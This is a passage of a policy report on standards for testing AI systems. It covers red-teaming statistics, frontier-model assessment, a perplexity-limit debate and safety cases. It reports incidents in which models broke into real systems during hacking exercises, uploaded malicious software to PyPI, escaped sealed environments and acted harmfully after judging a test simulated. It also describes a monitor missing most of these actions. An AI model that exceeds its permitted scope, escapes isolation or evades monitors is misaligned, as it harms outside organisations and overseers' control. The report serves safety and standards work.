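Common methods would help because "red teaming" can mean anything from an afternoon of trying hostile prompts to weeks of work by specialists. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as a critical thinking exercise that began with military war games, and argues that it is only a small part of the tools that AI security and safety need. A red team can show that a system has a weakness, but finding none doesn't prove that the system is strong, because the team may have lacked time, skill or imagination.

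#### Singapore's proposal for generative AI

Part 8 combines red teaming with benchmarking. Singapore announced it on 20 April 2026, the first day of SC 42's meeting there, and delegates discussed it that week, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*.

The project is older than the announcement suggests. According to an ISO/IEC project record, voting on the proposal had closed by 10 June 2025 and work started on 12 September. Under the usual 36-month limit, the final vote would be due by September 2028.

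Public records show little progress since the April meeting. The ISO/IEC project page mentions a working group draft but still lists part 8 at stage 20.00, the start of the preparatory stage. Countries have not yet received a committee draft for comment.

According to the ISO/IEC project proposal, testers of generative AI use fragmented methods, and companies, including model developers, are asking for common ones. The proposers want results that others can reproduce and compare. They present benchmarks and red teaming as complementary. A benchmark has targets or criteria fixed in advance, whereas a red team adapts its prompts as it learns how the system responds. Government AI safety institutes already combine the two.

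The scope is narrow in three ways:

- It covers only systems that take in text and produce text, so it excludes images and speech.
- Its red teaming covers only attacks through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to recover information about that data.
- It will set out what a good assessment should cover, without figures such as a minimum number of prompts.

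The proposers defend part 8's focus on prompts by pointing out that governments and companies do most of their red teaming with them. This focus should also make agreement easier. But a company could follow part 8 fully and learn nothing about whether someone had tampered with its training data.

Enterprise Singapore's claim that part 8 is the first of its kind is slightly overstated, because ISO/IEC 23282 is further along and, as the proposal acknowledges, already covers evaluating these systems. The new material in part 8 is mostly the red teaming and the advice on combining methods. The proposers plan to refer to ISO/IEC 23282 where the two overlap.

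### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the gas supplier now tests its chatbot on a random sample of 300 messages from customers who have reported a gas leak, and every answer is safe. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the sample might have missed the messages that lead to unsafe answers.

If the chance of an unsafe answer is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 safe answers in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

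(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

When a test finds no failures, testers can calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate, which is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. If the true rate were higher than the bound, at least one failure would have appeared more than 95% of the time. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, meaning that testers who always calculate the bound this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time.

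| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Unsafe answers per 10,000 messages at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 582 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Stronger claims require many more trials. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has four grades of reliability. For a safety function that acts only when needed, the second-highest grade requires fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. An engineer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support that claim by random testing alone.

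Even the 1% bound depends on assumptions that often fail for AI.

#### Customers change their questions

The bound applies only to messages like those in the sample. Suppose the supplier had drawn its 300 messages from all customer questions, of which 1% mention a smell of gas. The chatbot answers half of those unsafely and everything else safely, so its overall failure rate is 0.5%. A sample of 300 would show no failures 22% of the time, and the supplier would report a bound of 1%. If a cold winter raised the share of questions mentioning a smell of gas to 10%, the failure rate would rise to 5%, five times the bound, without any change to the chatbot.

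A separate result for each type of question would help, but each result would be based on few messages. If three of the 300 messages were about gas leaks and the chatbot answered all three safely, the upper bound on its rate of unsafe answers to gas-leak questions would still be 63%.

The trials may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the tester wrote 30 questions in ten versions each. If the chatbot always handles the ten versions of a question alike, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5%.

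AI systems can also change their own surroundings. Part 3 gives the example of self-driving cars, which engineers have tested on roads full of human drivers. As more self-driving cars join the traffic, those tests become less representative.

#### Attackers look for failures

A company can learn about ordinary customers from random sampling, but an attacker chooses prompts that are likely to work and can keep trying. Even if each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker could then publish the successful prompt for others to use.

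For the same reason, 300 failed attacks by a red team do not put a 1% upper bound on the success rate of future attacks. The team did not draw its attacks at random from those that future attackers will try, and someone may later invent a better one.

#### Developers change the model

The bound applies only to the version the supplier tested. If the developer replaces the model, the supplier has no trials of the new one. Much of the old behaviour may carry over after a small update, but that is a judgement about the update, which the 300 old answers cannot confirm.

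Part 3 advises organisations to account for software updates, improved algorithms and new data when they plan their analysis, and it describes repeated evaluation after release. A company that rents its model may find this advice hard to follow if the developer does not announce every change.

### Where the gaps are

The table covers AI systems in general. It draws on published standards, drafts and project scopes, and on national schemes where ISO/IEC texts are lacking.

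| Subject | What exists | In drafting | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail thresholds | A list of qualities (ISO/IEC 25059) and guidance on evaluating them (ISO/IEC TS 25058) | A second edition of ISO/IEC 25058 with quality measures | Minimum results for particular uses of AI |
| Reproducibility across laboratories | Common test processes and records (part 2) | More consistent methods for generative AI (part 8) | Regular comparisons in which several laboratories test the same AI system |
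| Validity of benchmarks | Individual benchmarks that SC 42 cites as examples | ISO/IEC TR 42106, ISO/IEC 23282 and part 8 | An agreed way to show that a score predicts behaviour in use |
| Testing of agents that use tools | General test guidance and Singapore's national starter kit | Red-teaming guidance for all types of AI (part 7) | An ISO/IEC method for testing what agents do as well as what they write |
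| Retesting after updates | Risk-based test planning (part 2) | Advice on repeated evaluation (part 3) | Agreed rules on which changes require which tests |
| Competence of testers | ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories in general, and Singapore's accreditation scheme | ISO/IEC 42007, on designing assessment schemes | International requirements for the skills of people who test AI systems |

Laboratories could follow part 8 and still produce very different evidence, because it will set no minimum number of prompts. One that tried 50 prompts and one that tried 5,000 might both report no failures, but their upper bounds on the failure rate would be 5.8% and 0.06%. The laboratories might also disagree about which answers count as failures, or test different versions of the model. Other fields measure such differences by sending the same sample to several laboratories. SC 42 could get help with this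 from TC 69, ISO's committee on statistical methods, which ISO lists among SC 42's liaison partners and which is responsible for ISO 5725, on the accuracy of measurement methods.

A benchmark can give reproducible results and still measure the wrong thing. For example, every laboratory might find that a chatbot scores 95% on exam questions about gas safety, even though it gives bad advice to frightened customers who describe leaks vaguely. Scores can also rise because the questions were in the model's training data. ISO/IEC TR 42106, an overview of benchmarking different qualities of AI systems, moved to the publication stage in February 2026, but a technical report cannot set requirements.

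MLCommons is helping to write part 8, where it hopes to establish what makes a benchmark useful and how to keep it relevant as AI improves. It has relevant experience, but it has an interest in the outcome because it publishes benchmarks. According to MLCommons, parts 2 and 3 already cite its benchmarks as examples. SC 42 could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring evidence of validity for every benchmark, including those it cites.

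Agents need different tests because their actions can cause harm. An agent might politely tell a customer that it cannot issue a refund while sending the money to the wrong account, and a tester who read only the text would pass it. Singapore's government launched a starter kit for testing agents on 14 October 2026, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways. Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026) describes how the kit checks which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what decisions it made. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* outlines a four-step process that includes identifying risks and designing tests. Part 8 grew partly out of an earlier Singaporean starter kit, so this one could also become the basis for an ISO/IEC proposal.

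AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that Singapore has announced an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI. ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for people who audit a company's AI management, but knowing how to interview staff and sample records does not qualify someone to test a chatbot by attacking it or to judge a statistical test. A national scheme can start to fill this gap, though a foreign buyer would want to know whether other countries accept its accreditations.

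### Who should set the pass mark?

SC 42 has good reason to keep pass marks out of general test standards, because people use AI for very different purposes. A 1% failure rate hardly matters for a film recommender, but it is alarming for a chatbot that advises people who smell gas. A single limit would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. According to AI Standards Hub, this is why ISO/IEC TS 25058 contains no exact thresholds.

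Technical experts also lack the authority to decide how much harm to accept. A stricter limit for the gas supplier might protect customers but leave more of them waiting on the phone. A legislature or safety regulator can weigh those effects and answer to the public for its choice. A committee for the gas industry would know more than SC 42 about how leaks happen and how quickly people need advice. Any of these bodies could tighten the limit as AI improved, without asking dozens of countries to agree a new test method.

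Lawmakers and standards committees risk each leaving the pass mark for the other to set. This could happen with the planned European Standard on accuracy for the EU's AI Act. If its drafters use ISO/IEC test methods that contain no pass mark, and don't set one themselves, developers will choose their own.

IEC 61508 defines grades of reliability, and engineers study the hazard to decide which grade a safety function needs. SC 42 could define similar grades for AI and let regulators or sector committees choose among them. This would work best for narrow systems with a clear definition of failure. For a general chatbot, the experts would first have to agree on what counts as a failure, and the highest grades would need far more trials than most companies now run.

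A general standard could also set minimum requirements for evidence without deciding how much risk is acceptable. It could require every laboratory to report the number of trials, how it chose them, which version of the model it tested and the upper bound on the failure rate. Part 8's proposers have a reasonable case against fixing the number of prompts, since the right number depends on what the tester wants to show. Their proposal still allows such a reporting rule, which would let a buyer see whether "no failures" came from 50 trials or 5,000.

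## Standards for assessing the most capable models

No ISO or IEC standard gives a method for deciding whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) is safe enough to release. AI developers and government institutes wrote most of the methods now in use, and each developer sets its own limits. In June 2026 an American standards committee began recruiting people to write a common framework.

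### What an assessment has to establish

Formal standards offer little help with the four questions a developer needs to answer before releasing a model that has extensive knowledge of biology and can operate other software on its own.

| What the assessor has to establish | Example | Formal method | Formal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Can the model help a novice grow a virus? | General guidance on benchmarks and red teaming, most of it in draft | None |
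| Tendency to act against instructions | Will the model break into a system that its user put off limits? | None | None |
| Strength of safeguards | Can an attacker get past the filter that blocks questions about viruses? | Red-teaming guidance in draft (ISO/IEC 42119-7 and 42119-8) | None |
| Acceptability of the remaining risk | Is the remaining chance of a serious attack low enough? | A general risk management process (ISO/IEC 23894) | None; the organisation sets its own criteria |

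The answers depend on one another. A weak filter hardly matters if the model has no dangerous knowledge, and a strong filter may make a model with such knowledge acceptable. But a filter on users' questions does little to stop a model from breaking into other systems while doing an ordinary task. Judging the remaining risk also requires information that no test of the model can supply, such as how many people want to make a biological weapon and how far they could get without AI.

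Developers set most thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum counted 12 major developers that had done so. According to the Forum, developers use these frameworks to specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

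A threshold like this is qualitative, so two developers could test similar models and disagree about whether the models had crossed it. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers*, the variety of approaches makes it hard to compare developers' practices or see the overall risk.

The result of an assessment also depends on the baseline. If a developer compares each new model with last year's models, each release may seem to add only a little help, even though the total keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open question and calls for "inclusive public discourse" on how much risk to accept in return for a model's benefits.

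A model can pass China's standard for generative AI if 90% of its sampled answers are free of the listed risks. This threshold would not work for assessing the most capable models, because someone trying to make a weapon might need only one useful answer.

### The cost of measuring help with biology

Developers often start with benchmarks because they cost little to run. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) notes that leading models already outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. But these benchmarks do not test whether a beginner would ask the model the right questions or could follow its advice in a laboratory.

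Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. They registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results. It was the largest public trial of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and they typically involved ten people or fewer or were short.

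This does not prove that the models gave no help. Suppose a trial of 153 people has two groups of about equal size, and 10% of the people without a model complete the tasks. The trial could reliably detect a difference only if the model raised the success rate to about 27%. To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, the number of people needed in each group is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 682

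Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The two groups together would have nearly nine times as many people as the real trial, and all of them would need bench space, materials and supervision. A rise of five percentage points could still matter a lot if many people were trying to make a weapon.

Developers also release new models faster than anyone can run trials. They have released much stronger models since mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the best model today. A standard requiring a large trial before every release would therefore be unworkable.

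ISO 14155, the standard for clinical investigations of medical devices, is a useful precedent. It covers how to design, run and report a trial, and leaves regulators to decide which devices are good enough. A similar standard for AI could specify what help the comparison group may use, and require testers to report the smallest effect they could have detected. It could also specify when a cheaper test may replace a trial. Someone would first have to show that the cheaper test predicts results in the laboratory, which would take several more trials. The drafters would have to keep the most sensitive tasks out of the text, because anyone can buy a standard.

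### No agreed yardstick for capability

If developers agreed on a general measure of a model's ability, they could use it to decide how much testing the model needs. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to set shared limits across the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each token (a word or part of a word), the tester records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The "loss" is an average over all N tokens, and perplexity follows from it:

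loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Lower figures are better.

Developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each lab not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also want developers to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

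OpenAI presented the metric as a contribution to standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who hopes the metric will "inform shared safety standards", and Altman, who connects it to a promise that labs made under the "White House Accords" to establish standards and best practices.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main example compares OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal capability score. The figures come from 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the article, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

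| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

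Kaplan also argued that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best ones overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which is far from certain, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

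Mowshowitz points out that different companies' figures are also hard to compare, because companies use different data and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200, but the first splits it into 100 tokens and the second into 80. The first has an average loss of 2 per token and a perplexity of 7.4, while the second has an average loss of 2.5 and a perplexity of 12.2, so the second looks much worse.

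A standards committee could solve this part of the problem fairly easily by requiring everyone to use the same passages and divide the total loss by the number of characters. A trusted laboratory would have to keep the passages secret so that no developer could train on them, and it would need access to each model as it was before reinforcement learning.

Kaplan objects that loss does not capture much of what makes a model capable, a problem that consistent measurement would not fix. He proposes also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. No formal standard gives a method for measuring any of these.

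### No agreed rules for isolating a test

Testing a model's hacking skills can cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and the instructions did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

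In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Two other testers had incidents with different causes. OpenAI disclosed its own on 21 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The precautions in the table come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes what the company now asks of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards.

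| Tester | What went wrong | Relevant precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's partner | A configuration mistake left the exercise connected to the internet | Check the isolation before every evaluation |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute gave the model internet access on purpose, and the model took unauthorised actions | State what is out of bounds, and monitor the model live so that the test stops if it goes there |
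| OpenAI | Its models used an unknown flaw to escape from a sealed environment | Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test |

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each exercise is solvable, because a model that cannot finish a task the intended way often looks for another way. Testers should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false.

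These are one company's terms for its own partners, and an institute that tests models from several developers could face a different set from each. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for laboratories, dates from 2017, before testers had much reason to worry that the software they were testing might attack someone else. Requirements for isolation would be among the easier standards for frontier models to agree on, since hardly anyone gains from a test that harms outsiders and an inspector can check whether a network is closed. The committee would still have to update them often, because a list of known flaws would not have stopped the models that escaped from OpenAI's environment.

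The same incidents show how hard it is to measure a model's tendency to misbehave. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not predicted anything this severe. Anthropic had never tested a model with an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and that could not be solved within the permitted scope.

Anthropic then simulated one exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that it was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. A standard that set a maximum rate of misbehaviour would mean little until testers knew which scenarios predict how a model behaves in real use.

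Monitoring can fail for a related reason. In the original incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the record of the incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% after researchers removed the model's reasoning, leaving only its instructions, actions and their results. An assessor who tests safeguards separately from the model's own behaviour could miss this kind of failure.

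### The American frontier project

INCITS 594202x, *Information Technology—Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*, may be the first formal standards project specifically for these models. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), published on 16 June, opened the project to people from industry, government, academia and civil society.

The project covers the whole process of managing risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems. ANSI gives advanced cyber and biological threats as examples of these risks. It does not mention models that act against instructions, but the project could include them, since Rohit Israni, who chairs INCITS's AI committee, refers to "increasingly autonomous and capable systems".

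The Frontier Model Forum supports the project. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, was due to chair a session on the subject at an ANSI conference on 29 July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. ANSI's announcement is an invitation to start drafting but gives no date for a draft or plan for taking the result to ISO and IEC.

The United States could offer SC 42 a finished text, either for adoption without changes or as the starting point for a normal project in which other countries could change it. China and the EU's members would probably insist on a normal project for a text that the American AI industry had helped to write. A framework that was not adopted internationally could still influence several of the leading developers, because they are American.

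### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already sets detailed expectations for these models. The code is voluntary and helps companies comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models that pose "systemic risk", and covers weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control over a model. Under the code, a developer writes a Safety and Security Framework, evaluates its models and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it sets itself.

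According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Commitment 8 of the code requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report adds a checklist and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

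A committee could fairly easily turn this part of the code into a management system standard, because an auditor can check whether a company has assigned a job and funded it. But a well-organised company could still set its acceptable risk too high.

Following the code gives no presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, only harmonised standards can provide one. The AI Act lets companies rely on the code until a harmonised standard covers the same duties, which implies that such a standard will eventually follow. JTC 21's current standards concern high-risk systems, so the Commission would have to request a new standard for general-purpose models.

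### Government institutes and the developers' forum

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is developing voluntary guidelines on the security of AI agents, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that organisations' frequent requests to NIST included restricting each agent to the tools it needs, monitoring that can undo an agent's actions, and standardised evaluation.

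NIST can pass methods directly to a standards committee through its pilot of "zero drafts". The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked that NIST's draft on testing explain more clearly how hard it is to specify the capabilities and risks of advanced models. The Forum added that developers often do far more "threat modelling" (working out who might cause harm and how before choosing the tests) for frontier models than for other AI.

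The UK AI Security Institute publishes some of its methods, including Inspect, free software for running evaluations. It also belongs to an international network of similar institutes that governments set up in 2024. Several members have tested the same models and compared their results. A committee drafting a standard could use these comparisons to learn which details affect results, such as how many attempts a model gets, and so which details a test method must specify.

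Little of this work has fed into that of ISO and IEC. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) found that relationships between standards bodies and the institutes appeared weak, although MLCommons and another consortium, the Partnership on AI, had formal links with SC 42. Britain can improve this by having institute staff join ART/1 and by offering their methods to ETSI, as the government did with its code on AI cyber security.

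The Frontier Model Forum can contribute its members' experience of testing their own models. One of its reports describes a "threat simulation", in which novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without. According to its 2025 report on thresholds, members are also developing standard ways to assess capabilities and experiments to check whether safeguards work. The Forum can bring this material to INCITS, or apply for the right to submit specifications directly to ISO and IEC.

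Developers know their models better than anyone else, but they also benefit from tests that their models can pass. Their testing methods would be more credible if an institute had tried them on the same models and published any differences in the results.

### When is a method ready to standardise?

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and concluded that ISO, IEC and similar bodies should leave the newest technical problems to others. They distinguish "trailing-edge" issues, which people already understand fairly well, from "leading-edge" ones, such as how to evaluate the latest models. Standards bodies would write high-level rules on trailing-edge issues, while institutes and industry groups would supply the technical detail and update it as models changed.

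They also argue that standards could give false assurance. Companies update large language models constantly, so a certificate could lose its value soon after an auditor issued it. A fixed test can also lose its value, because developers may train their models to do well on it. A buyer or minister might then trust a model because it had met an international standard, even though its score no longer predicted how it would behave.

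They also do not think the quicker ISO and IEC procedures solve the problem, because these are still slow compared with AI development and their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get the text they want. Wider participation is desirable, but some interviewees said it had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that the committee had nearly settled.

People who want standards sooner can cite Anthropic's release of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that teach a model to accept failure when a task is impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now believes that removing the exercises was a mistake. No outside rule required the company to stop and investigate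 if a model's results worsened by a given amount.

Anthropic also revised its account of the hacking incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It published the correction itself and signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for an outside investigation.

Roberts and Ziosi give another reason not to leave everything to industry. Internet companies had to agree on common standards for their products to work together. An unsafe AI model can still work well with other products, so its developer has less reason to cooperate on a strict safety standard unless a government or a large customer insists.

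Some parts of risk management also do not depend on mature AI tests. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adapts practices from aviation and nuclear power, and recommends doing much of the work before the final training run. Before it knows how well a model will score, a company can choose its risk limits and decide who may stop a release. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include staff of the AI Standards Hub, compares developers' frameworks with existing standards to improve how developers manage these risks.

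The case for waiting is strongest for tests of a model's tendency to misbehave, where a slightly different scenario can change the result. It is weak for rules on how to isolate tests and report results. Roberts and Ziosi's evidence covers only fairness in language models, and they do not claim that it represents all of AI. The need to keep a hacking exercise off the public internet varies far less between countries than fairness, which depends on national law and culture.

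Their division of labour seems sensible, but somebody has to approve the technical detail. If a standard required "a recognised method" for testing biological risk and only the developers' own forum had published one, developers would still be setting their own tests. A committee could prevent this by accepting a method only after a laboratory independent of the method's author had reproduced the results.

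Committees rarely have evidence of how well a standard works when they decide whether to confirm or revise it. In 2026 NIST published a report that sketches a way to evaluate whether an AI standard achieves its goals, such as reducing harm or promoting trust.

### Reporting templates, specifications and safety cases

Even if a committee cannot agree on a test or a pass mark, it can still agree on what developers should report. A template for assessing biological risk might ask which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, what help the comparison group had and how large an effect the trial could have detected. Readers could then see when two companies' claims of "no significant help" were based on very different evidence. However, a company could complete the template honestly and still have run a poor test.

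Incident reports need a separate template. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments from formal notification to a designated authority. Within hours of learning about a new way to escape a test environment, a company might tell other developers, before it knows enough to write a formal report. SC 42's project on incident reporting could give the formal reports common definitions, so that an authority could tell whether five companies had reported the same problem or different ones.

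Technical specifications suit subjects where people agree on the aim but are still improving the methods. A specification on isolating tests could require a check before each evaluation, a written scope and a monitor that can stop the test. It could leave laboratories to choose their software. SC 42 could later turn it into a full standard.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each one. For the model that knows a lot of biology, part of the case might look like this:

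| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model will not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon | The three claims below | Fails if the claims below leave out a way to cause harm |
| The filter blocks dangerous questions | A red team made 300 attempts and none succeeded | Future attackers may find better methods |
| The company will notice if someone gets past the filter | Monitors caught 95% of staged attacks | Real attacks may look different |
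| The company can stop misuse in time | Staff closed test accounts within an hour | An hour may be long enough to get the answer |

This format lets a developer combine evidence that no single test could provide, and it lets a reviewer see where the argument is weakest. It also accommodates change better than a fixed test. If the company replaces the filter, it has to find new evidence for that claim and check whether the others still hold.

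Committees can use an existing format. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, from the software engineering committee SC 7, sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of an "assurance case", a broader term that includes safety cases. It does not cover the quality of the evidence. A standard for frontier models could add to these requirements by specifying which claims every case must address, including the model's tendency to act against instructions, and which events require a developer to revise its case.

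The main danger is that the people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed it was safe and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. In industries such as nuclear power, a regulator reviews the operator's safety case and can refuse permission to operate. The UK AI Security Institute has no such power, so it could not stop a model's release even if it found the developer's safety case unconvincing.
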